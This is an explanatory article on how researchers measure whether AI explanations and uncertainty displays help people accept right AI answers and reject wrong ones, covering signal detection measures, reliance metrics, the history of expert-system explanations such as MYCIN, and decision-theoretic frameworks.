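# Do explanations and uncertainty displays help people judge AI answers?

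## How reliance on AI advice is measured

People take advice from AI systems on matters such as breast scans, loan applications and disputed news stories. Usually the system proposes an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. Because the systems make mistakes, accepting every answer is risky, but someone who rejects every answer gets no benefit from the system.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 200 people each judged whether sixteen hotel reviews were written by guests or invented for pay. After answering, for example, "genuine", a participant saw a program's verdict, such as "fake", and could keep the answer or switch. For half of the participants, the program also coloured the words that weighed most in its verdict.

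Designers add confidence scores, hedged wording, links to sources and the system's visible reasoning to AI answers in the hope that people will judge them better. These displays may help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, or they may only make people accept more answers. Telling these effects apart depends a good deal on what one counts, and the counting starts from four possible outcomes.

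| | The person accepts the AI's answer | The person rejects the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

These definitions apply to each answer separately, so using AI a lot is not in itself overreliance. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that never errs does not overrely. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A judge overrelies by accepting a mistaken high-risk rating, which may keep the defendant in prison longer, and underrelies by dismissing a correct rating.

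### What can stand beside an answer

Most experiments compare some display with prediction-only support, which means the AI's answer and nothing else.

Several displays give reasons for an AI's answer. A feature attribution marks the parts of the input that most influenced the answer, like the coloured words in the hotel review. For an image, this is a saliency map, which colours the regions that mattered. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases with their outcomes, such as three earlier reviews that turned out to be fake. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the AI to answer differently. For example, the program would have labelled the review genuine without the word "luxurious". A language model can also write a rationale, which is ordinary prose that justifies the answer. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, the text generated before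 the answer, which the interface may show in full or as a summary.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer, and many do so only approximately. The coloured words came from LIME, a technique that fits a simpler model to the inputs and outputs of the real one and takes the weights from the simpler model. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that such approximations lose information, though people may find them easier to follow.

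Other displays concern how likely the answer is to be right. A confidence score gives the likelihood as a number ("82% fake"), and hedged wording expresses it in words ("this is probably fake"). A prediction set lists several possible answers and is built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Citations point to sources the person can check.

Confidence scores are only worth reading if they match the facts. Researchers call a system calibrated when, among all the answers to which it attaches confidence *p*, a share *p* are right:

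P(answer is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every value of *p*

When a system is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration alone is not enough for deciding which answers to accept. A system that is right 80% of the time and prints "80%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to reject. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that a useful cue has to vary from case to case, because a person who sees the same kind of output every time has no basis for following it in some cases and overriding it in others.

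### Accepting more and judging better

The obvious test of a display, whether people get more cases right with it than without it, can mislead. Suppose there are 100 yes/no cases, so that rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, and an explanation changes how often people accept the AI's answers.

| | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85% | 95% |
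| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 80% |
| Cases the person gets right if the AI is right 80 times | 68 + 8 = 76 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Cases the person gets right if the AI is right 50 times | 42.5 + 20 = 62.5 | 47.5 + 10 = 57.5 |

With an AI that is right 80 times out of 100, the explanation raises people's score from 76 to 80, which is what they would have scored by accepting every answer unread. They accept more right answers, but they also accept 16 wrong ones instead of 12. Their score rises only because the AI is right so often. If it were right just 50 times, the same change in behaviour would lower their score by five points. In this example, the change raises the score only when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

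The effect of an explanation on people's accuracy depends partly on the mix of right and wrong answers the experimenter shows them. The program in the hotel-review study was 86% accurate on reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues picked eight right and eight wrong answers for each participant, to see enough errors. A display that makes people accept more of the AI's answers will look worse in a design like that than in ordinary use.

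Agreement with the AI, another common measure, misleads in a different way. Without the explanation, the people in the example accept 80 answers from a system that is right 80 times, which seems ideal. But 12 of the answers they accept are wrong, and they reject 12 right ones.

What one wants to know is how well people separate right answers from wrong ones, apart from how readily they accept answers in general. This is discrimination, and the standard tool for measuring it is signal detection theory, which deals with people who have to pick out a signal from noise. In this setting right answers are the signal and wrong answers the noise. Imagine that every AI answer strikes the person as more or less convincing. Right answers are somewhat more convincing on average, so the two kinds form two overlapping bell curves, and the person accepts whatever lies above some threshold. Discrimination,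 written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, the definition that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to decisions with machine help. The position of the threshold, written *c*, is a separate matter. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compute both from the two acceptance rates:

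*d′* = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

*c* = −½ [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(85%) is about 1.04. A negative *c* means that people lean towards accepting the AI's advice.

For the hundred cases, *d′* is 0.78 without the explanation (1.04 − 0.25, subtracted before rounding) and 0.80 with it (1.64 − 0.84), while *c* falls from −0.64 to −1.24. The explanation lowered the threshold but barely changed the distance between the two curves. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. If this explanation had raised the acceptance of right answers to 95% and left the acceptance of wrong ones at 60%, *d′* would have risen to 1.39 and the score to 84.

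An experiment by Mishra and colleagues came close to the invented case. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate by raising adherence to the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. People followed the advice more when the two agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not indicate whether the participant or the AI was right.

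The formula for *d′* fails when someone accepts all or none of either the correct or the wrong answers, because z of 0% or 100% is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses the usual correction, which replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. With eight wrong answers per person, someone who rejects all eight is counted as having accepted 6.25% of them. *d′* is therefore a rough measure for one person who saw only a handful of errors.

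### Answers before and after advice

Acceptance rates have a further problem. If the woman with the hotel review already thought it was fake, and the program then says "fake", her agreement may owe nothing to the program. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by borrowing a design from research on human advice, the judge-advisor system. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Cases where the first answer and the advice coincide drop out, because nobody can tell whether reliance took place. The remaining cases give two measures:

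Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person stayed put ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0% to 100%, and a perfect judge of advice scores 100% on each. In the hotel-review experiment, RAIR was 29.6% without the coloured words and 38.9% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

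Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise bad advice, which seems generous. Without the coloured words, participants who disagreed with the program switched to its answer in 29.6% of the cases where it was right and 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong. By the formula above, those rates give a *d′* of about 0.04, which is almost no discrimination; people mostly kept their original answers. With the coloured words, *d′* is about 0.23. Both values are rough because they come from group averages, but the increase suggests a small gain in discrimination, unlike the pattern in the hundred cases.

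This kind of stubbornness is common. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects ranging from skin lesions to deepfake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63, a bias towards rejecting the AI's answer. In the hundred cases, *c* had the opposite sign, largely because Berger and colleagues count only disagreements, while an acceptance rate over all cases includes the many where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Sixteen further conditions in their data included explanations, and neither discrimination nor bias shifted in any consistent direction.

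Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the two-step design changes the task by making people answer first. People may anchor on their own answer, which could explain the low RAIR, and having to think before seeing advice may itself reduce overreliance. (Interface designers use the same step deliberately and call it cognitive forcing.) For experiments that recorded no first answer, Berger and colleagues compare the advised group, case by case, with a group that worked without AI. There are also simpler before-and-after measures, several of which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out. One of these, the switch fraction, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, Eckhardt and colleagues describe the weight of advice, which is (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). Someone who prices a car at 10,000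 euros, sees advice of 12,000 and settles on 11,500 has a weight of 0.75. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good.

### Disagreement over the definitions

The field has not settled on one of these schemes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Ten used the plain two-by-two scheme, ten used the before-and-after scheme, and two used a third, "technology dominance", which expresses the influence of the advice as odds ratios. Casolin and colleagues show that the schemes can classify the same case differently. If the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong, the case counts as overreliance in the two-by-two scheme, as "detrimental reliance" in technology dominance, and as neither in the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues. Overreliance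 rates from different studies therefore often measure different quantities.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection to the two-by-two table. Many experiments find that people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers sort the same people's errors by the table, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong answers, which suggests that they should have followed it less. Guo and colleagues resolve this by defining reliance as the rate at which a person sides with the AI when the two disagree. Overreliance and underreliance then mean a rate above or below that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. Guo and colleagues also calculate two separate losses, one from following the AI too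 often or too rarely and one from following it on the wrong occasions. The second measures discrimination in units of payoff. The table is still handier for describing a single decision, but it cannot show whether someone who accepts many wrong answers should be more sceptical in general.

Many studies have only asked people how much they trust the system, without measuring their behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and people can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts her bank adviser but takes the advice because it is her best option. In their experiment, the coloured words raised RAIR by nine points but barely changed average trust (4.45 on a seven-point scale without them, 4.40 with them). Participants who trusted the program more switched to its right answers more often, but they also gave up their own right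 answers more often, so a high trust rating reflects a person's threshold for accepting advice more than their discrimination between right and wrong advice. In a study of fact-checking, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a wider gap between attitudes and behaviour. Participants broadly welcomed explanations of the system's suggestions, four of them linked the explanations to a greater willingness to act on the advice, and eye-tracking confirmed that people looked at them, but the number of suggestions they accepted did not change.

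## What users say about explanations, from expert systems to rating scales

The belief that people want explanations from AI systems is much older than the experiments on whether explanations help them. It dates from expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules. Researchers at Stanford built one of the first, MYCIN, to diagnose infections and recommend drugs, and it could show why it was asking a question. The motive for this feature was practical, and *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, starts from the premise that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

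### What a rule trace showed

A doctor could type WHY to find out why MYCIN was asking a question. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. In response to the first WHY, the program printed the rule that would use the answer, by which a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. In response to the second, it printed the next rule, by which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. The third WHY led to rule 543, which applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is taking corticosteroids. Under that rule, three kinds of bacteria are possible causes, with *E. coli* weighted highest at 0.4.

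Such a rule trace is faithful, because the program printed the rules it was actually using. But Clancey found that it explained little when he tried to teach medical students with it through a tutoring program called GUIDON. One of MYCIN's rules forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The trace could show the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Doctors don't go through that reasoning for each child, so the rule's author had left it out. The order of MYCIN's questions was also hard to explain. The program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcohol before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543.

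Clancey also concluded that an explanation satisfies people only if it connects with something they already accept. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that account, though it still works as a memory aid. If a false explanation can satisfy people, satisfaction is a poor test of explanations. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, no longer regards even the fuller explanations he wanted in the 1970s as proof that a rule is correct. They record why someone wrote the rule, which helps people improve it later.

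Swartout found a similar problem in an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) shows that the program's trace for a patient with a thyroid disorder was mostly bookkeeping. The program reported adding the disorder to a list and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but it didn't state plainly that the dose would go down or explain why. The programmer had relied on the medical reasons when writing the program, but the program could work without them. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

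His solution, XPLAIN, generated the advice program from a causal model of the field and a set of general treatment principles, and recorded how it derived each step. A doctor who asked XPLAIN why it needed the patient's potassium level learned that low potassium and digitalis can both disturb the heart's pacemaking, so a patient with low potassium should get less digitalis.

Swartout thought that programs had to explain themselves to be acceptable to doctors, but he also hoped that explanations would help users notice when a system was being pushed beyond its expertise. Explanations that make a program more acceptable lead people to take more of its advice, but users who notice its limits have to reject some of that advice. Most of the early evidence concerns only acceptance.

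### What physicians and auditors said

The best-known survey of the period also came from Stanford, and Edward Shortliffe, who co-wrote it, was one of MYCIN's designers. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

| The system should... | Mean rating |
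|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Physicians ranked explanation first of the fifteen capabilities and did not insist on perfect accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians would reject even an accurate system if it gave its advice dogmatically. They recommend that systems justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", but do not consider that persuasive reasons might also lead physicians to accept bad advice.

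The 146 physicians were not representative of the profession. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a group of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated doctors, 41% of whom replied. Almost half of the 146 had never used a computer, and few of them can have tried the kind of program they were asked about. Their stated preferences are useful for predicting whether doctors would give such a program a chance, but the physicians could hardly know whether its explanations would help them catch a wrong diagnosis.

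According to *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, the builders of expert systems assumed that users needed explanations but had no theory of why people would use them. Some were disappointed by the results. Gilbert (1989) judged in *Explanation and dialogue* that edited traces helped developers find faults in a system's rules but were of limited value to most users.

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), one of the few experiments of the time, compared kinds of explanation. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system, which came with a trace of the rules, a justification of the reasoning or an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most, which supports Clancey and Swartout's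 view of what traces lacked. But Ye and Johnson measured changes in belief. They expect their result to carry over to fields like auditing, where decisions matter a great deal and are hard to check. In such fields, if an explanation leads people to accept bad advice, the mistake is hard to correct.

In 1999 Gregor and Benbasat reviewed this research in *Explanations from intelligent systems*. They found that people want explanations when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, or when they lack specific knowledge the task requires. People ignore explanations that take too much effort to get, so a system should show them automatically if it can do so without getting in the way. Well-designed explanations had improved users' performance, learning and opinion of the system. Gregor and Benbasat also predicted that explanations with adequate justification would be more persuasive and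 increase trust, agreement and acceptance. They list these effects as benefits, which is reasonable when the system knows more than its user and is usually right.

### Explanations for models without rules

Machine learning revived the question and made it harder to answer. MYCIN could show a trace of its rules because those rules were readable, but a neural network has millions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. Methods such as LIME, introduced in 2016, therefore explain a model without reading its weights. SHAP, published in 2017, divides a prediction among the input features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

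Suppose a credit model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20%, but predicts 70% for an applicant with a low income and high debts. Given only the income, it would predict 30%, and given only the debts, 40%. Income adds 10 points if counted first and 30 if counted second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 20 points. The debts get 30 by the same method, and the two shares add up to the 50-point gap between this applicant and the average. Such numbers are easier to read than network weights, but like a rule trace, they don't explain why low income should matter. Experiments on whether they improve decisions have had mixed results.

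DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded a programme called Explainable AI in these years. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) quotes the programme's definition, under which an explainable system should give users its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Such a system would do more than persuade users, since someone who knows its weaknesses has grounds for rejecting some of its answers. Trust was still a central concern, however. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2017) notes that researchers had studied explanations as a way to establish trust since the early expert systems.

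Around the same time, critics inside the field objected that developers were relying on their own sense of what a good explanation was. Miller's 2019 review drew on research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other, including the finding that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed in 2017 that researchers state how they evaluate an explanation. In their scheme, which Rogha summarises, the most demanding tests have domain experts do the real task. Less demanding tests use lay people and simplified tasks, and the least demanding use no people, only a numerical proxy for explanation quality.

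### Ratings against performance

Studies with people often used questionnaires. Hoffman and colleagues proposed the best-known one, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in 2018. Users rate on a five-point scale how much they agree with statements about an explanation, such as that it helps them understand how the tool works, has enough detail, seems complete and is useful to their goals. The final item, on whether the explanation lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to, comes closest to measuring appropriate reliance. But it records only users' opinions of their own judgement, and people who rely too much on the tool can't notice this unless its mistakes come to light.

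Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether users' opinions of explanations predict performance. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers by showing four similar plates (an example-based explanation) in one half of the session and by listing the ingredients it had recognised in the other. The lists could expose errors, as when they included avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

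In the first experiment, participants knew the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. Researchers often use this kind of proxy task because it shows whether people understand the system, which is roughly DARPA's aim of conveying how a system will behave. The analysis included 183 of the 200 people recruited online. They took seven minutes on average, or at most about 17 seconds per plate. In the second experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and made their own decision about the plate, as they would in practice.

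Participants trusted and preferred the example plates in the proxy task, where they predicted the AI's answers, and the ingredient lists in the more realistic task, where they made the decisions themselves. Yet in the decision task they were better at recognising the AI's errors with the example plates. A designer who relied on the ratings from that task would have chosen the lists, and users would have caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

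Buçinca and colleagues suggest that proxy tasks mislead because they force people to study the explanation, while someone busy with a decision can skim or skip it. The ratings are also limited, because participants in the first experiment rated their trust only once after each block of twelve plates, of which the AI got nine right and three wrong. A single rating cannot show whether they trusted the AI when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong.

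Observing people directly brings other difficulties. Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants to think aloud while they decided, and learned something about why participants preferred one explanation to the other. But the researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the task.

### Understanding that shrinks on inspection

People also misjudge how much an explanation has taught them. Psychologists call the general tendency the illusion of explanatory depth. To measure it, they ask people to rate how well they could explain something, then to explain it and rate their explanation. The second rating is usually lower. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same pattern with SHAP explanations in a spreadsheet-like interface. They observed 40 people in moderated sessions and ran the study online with another 107.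 The participants, who had no technical background, used explanations of individual predictions to try to work out how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

People rarely face such an examination when they use an AI system, so the inflated feeling may persist and affect their ratings. Language models could make this worse. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025), a study presented as a conference poster, cites earlier experiments in which searching the internet for explanations increased the illusion, and reports that interacting with ChatGPT also increases it.

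An explanation may not need content to earn trust. In social psychology, people comply more readily with a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason carries no information. Eiband and colleagues tested whether software explanations have a similar effect in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people, split into three groups, used a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, a real one, or text that had the form of an explanation but conveyed nothing. The groups given real and empty explanations reported similar levels of trust. This is weak evidence that the two work equally well, because such a small study could easily have missed a difference. It does suggest comparing an explanation with an empty one of the same length, as well as with none, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of having an explanation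 at all.

Self-reports still have some value. In the 2026 fact-checking study, people's ratings of their own reliance were at least loosely related to how often they agreed with the AI, so ratings give some indication of how readily a person accepts advice. They are also relevant to adoption, since doctors who dislike a program may never open it.

Users' comments are most dependable when they concern the design itself. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the old digitalis program and ask questions aloud as they went, while he answered. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was upcoming surgery, which can make patients more sensitive to the drug, but the program had no way to explain this. Another hesitated when the program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, because the patient's kidneys were working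 abnormally but steadily. Swartout did not formally analyze the transcripts, but he could see from this exchange that the question was ambiguous.

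## Models of what an explanation can add to a decision

Ratings and comments show what users think of a display. Before anyone has used it, researchers can also calculate the most it could improve users' decisions, using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty.

### A display that sorts cases

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no cases and gets 80 right. Its user, working alone, gets 70% right in any group of cases. With nothing else to go on, the user does best to accept every answer and get 80 right. Now a display adds a green or amber mark to each answer.

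| | Cases | AI right | User right alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 60 | 57 (95%) | 42 (70%) | Accept the AI's answer |
| Amber | 40 | 23 (57.5%) | 28 (70%) | Decide alone |

A person who accepts the green answers and decides the amber cases alone gets 57 + 28 = 85 right, five more than by accepting every answer. Those five extra correct decisions are the value of information, which is the expected result of the best decisions with the display minus that of the best decisions without it.

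The marks help because they pick out a group of cases in which the user does better than the AI. If the marks fell at random, the AI would be right on 80% of both the green and the amber cases, and the user would do best to accept all its answers. The display would not help, however convincing it looked, and it could do harm. A user who trusted the marks and decided the amber cases without the AI would score 48 + 28 = 76 rather than 80.

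A display can also separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones without improving any decision. Suppose the AI were right on 51 of the green cases and 29 of the amber ones. The amber answers would be less reliable, but at 72.5% they would still be right more often than the user, at 70%, so the marks would give the user no reason to change any decision. A display is useful only if it gives the user new information about whether the AI is correct, and that information is strong enough to change what the user should do.

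The score of 85 depends on some generous assumptions. All errors count the same, and deciding forty cases alone takes no effort, contrary to a cost-benefit account of checking. The user also knows how reliable each colour is, which people would in practice have to learn from experience. After learning the outcomes of ten amber cases, about one person in three would have seen the AI get seven or more right, and would have no reason to stop accepting its amber answers.

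The most important assumption is that the user is equally good at green and amber cases. If the amber cases are hard for everyone, the user might still get 70 right overall, with 48 green and 22 amber. Accepting the AI's green answers and deciding the amber cases alone then gives 57 + 22 = 79, so the display adds nothing. If the user is instead strong where the AI is weak, with 34 green and 36 amber cases right, the same policy gives 93.

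Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, some strategies guarantee a gain even if the person is unsure how good each source is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines an AI's value to a particular person as the information the two have together minus the information the person already has. When choosing a model, a more accurate one may therefore add little if it has improved only on cases the person could already handle. Attempts to fit confidence scores to the user's own confidence as well as to the AI's accuracy follow the same reasoning.

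### The rational benchmark and two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework applies this kind of calculation to experiments. It defines reliance by what people do when they disagree with the AI. In the example with the marks, if the user's errors are independent of the AI's, the two disagree on 38 of the 100 cases on average. They are both right on 56 and both wrong on 6, and in those cases it doesn't matter whose answer the user picks. The 38 disagreements divide as follows (the fractions are averages).

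| | AI right, user wrong | User right, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 17.1 | 2.1 |
| Amber | 6.9 | 11.9 |

The analysis starts with a *rational baseline*, the score from always following the AI or always following one's own judgement, whichever is higher. Here it is 80. The *rational benchmark* is the score of an imaginary decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities, sees both answers and the available information, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right. That score is 56 + 17.1 + 11.9 = 85. The gap of five cases is the most that combining the user and the AI can add, and the analysis measures losses in units of this gap.

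Real people usually score below the benchmark. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate one more score, that of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but may choose the occasions. Writing *R* for the benchmark, *R₀* for the baseline, *Rᵐ* for this restricted ideal and *B* for the person's actual score:

Reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) ÷ (*R* − *R₀*)

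Discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R₀*)

A user who sides with the AI in every disagreement scores 80. No one who always sides with the AI could do better, so *Rᵐ* is also 80 and the whole shortfall is reliance loss. Another user ignores the marks, sides with the AI in a random half of the disagreements, and scores 56 + 12 + 7 = 75. An ideal user would also side with the AI in about half of the disagreements, but almost entirely on the green cases. The reliance loss is therefore only about 0.03, while the discrimination loss is nearly 2, or almost twice what the combination could have added.

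The split needs careful reading, however, because it defines the right rate of reliance as the right rate for someone who can tell the cases apart. If the user who scored 75 never learned to read the marks, they would gain five cases by accepting every AI answer, even though, by this analysis, they follow the AI at almost the right rate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a measure aimed at reducing one loss will probably affect the other.

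In one of the experiments they reanalyse, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation of its top answer, of its top two answers, or of one or two depending on the case. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied too much on the AI, because explanations had helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

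The reanalysis confirms that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But the restricted ideal scored almost as well as the benchmark, so following the AI too often accounted for little of their loss in score. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Telling participants to be more sceptical in general would have helped them little. They needed a way to recognise the questions on which the AI was likely to fail, and Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should provide information about this, not just describe how the AI decides.

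The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than which of the two losses is larger. When every case is a different text, a benchmark calculated directly from the data in effect assumes advance knowledge of each outcome, which no participant could have. The main reanalysis uses this generous benchmark. Guo and colleagues also calculated a stricter one, which groups similar cases before estimating the probabilities, and report that it supports the same conclusions.

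Their method can also show that an experiment had little chance of success. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people used an AI to help them judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was much better at this than they were. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by overruling the AI.

### Which accuracies are possible at a given reliance level

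The benchmark requires a record of what people would have answered alone, which many experiments lack. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out what one can conclude about yes/no tasks from the AI's accuracy and the share of its answers that people accept.

Take an AI that is right on 80 of 100 cases and a user who accepts 90 of its answers. The user rejects only ten, so at least ten of the twenty wrong answers get through and the score cannot exceed 90. If all ten rejections hit right answers, it falls to 70. In general, with AI accuracy *a* and acceptance rate *A*, both in per cent:

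|*a* + *A* − 100| ≤ accuracy ≤ 100 − |*a* − *A*|

| Answers accepted | Lowest possible accuracy | Accuracy if the user accepts at random | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 56% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 74% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A perfect score is possible only when the acceptance rate equals the AI's accuracy, *a*. To beat the AI, the user must accept more than (2*a* − 100)% of its answers, which is 60% here. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 80%, so a user who overrules it in a quarter of cases will do worse than the AI, however skilled they are. Users who accept too many answers can still beat the AI unless they accept all of them.

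In this example, a user can reach 80% accuracy with any acceptance rate from 60% to 100%. A user who does so while accepting 60% of the answers has rejected all twenty wrong ones and twenty right ones. A user who accepts every answer also reaches 80%, possibly without reading any of them. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues want experiments to report acceptance as well as accuracy.

They apply this to a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, in which an AI that was right about 67% of the time came with static or interactive explanations. With static explanations, participants accepted 86% of its answers and were right 61.5% of the time. With interactive ones, they accepted 88% and were right 60.7% of the time. Someone who accepted 86% of the answers at random would expect to be right 62.5% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations accepted 85% of the right answers and 87%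 of the wrong ones, so they showed no sign of telling right answers from wrong ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, called *Q*, which measures where a person's accuracy falls between the lowest and highest possible values at their acceptance rate. The AI's accuracy is part of the formula and affects the result, although they recommend *Q* for comparing studies because they say it does not depend on the AI's accuracy. When people accept at least as many answers as the AI gets right, someone who accepts at random has a *Q* equal to the AI's error rate, which is 0.33 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues and 0.43 in another study they compare it with. Part of the gap between the two studies' scores, 0.29 and 0.53, therefore comes from the AIs' different error rates.

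Small samples can also mislead. If an AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and a user accepts 95 of its answers at random, the user has a 31% chance of scoring higher than the AI by luck. If the AI is right on seven of ten cases and the user accepts seven answers at random, the chance is about 18%.

### Explanations that contain nothing new

The marks in the example gave the user new information, but most explanations come from a program that computes them from the input and the AI's answer, for example by choosing which words to colour. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who already has the input and the answer, because that user could have worked out the colours and everything that follows from them. The proof uses a theorem by David Blackwell, which shows that processing a piece of information can't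 make it more informative.

Anyone who shows people explanations of this kind is therefore betting that people cannot get everything out of the input by themselves. This is usually a safe bet. A radiologist may look at a whole scan and still miss a shadow that a saliency map would have pointed out. Even so, the result changes what researchers should calculate before they test an explanation, and Guo and colleagues propose three quantities:

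- The *theoretic value* is what an ideal user gains from the input, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is. If it is small, no explanation can help much.
- The *human-complementary value* is what remains to be gained once the ideal user has seen people's own decisions. If people already use most of the information in the input, an explanation has little left to bring out.
- The *behavioural value* is the difference the explanation makes in an experiment, which can be negative.

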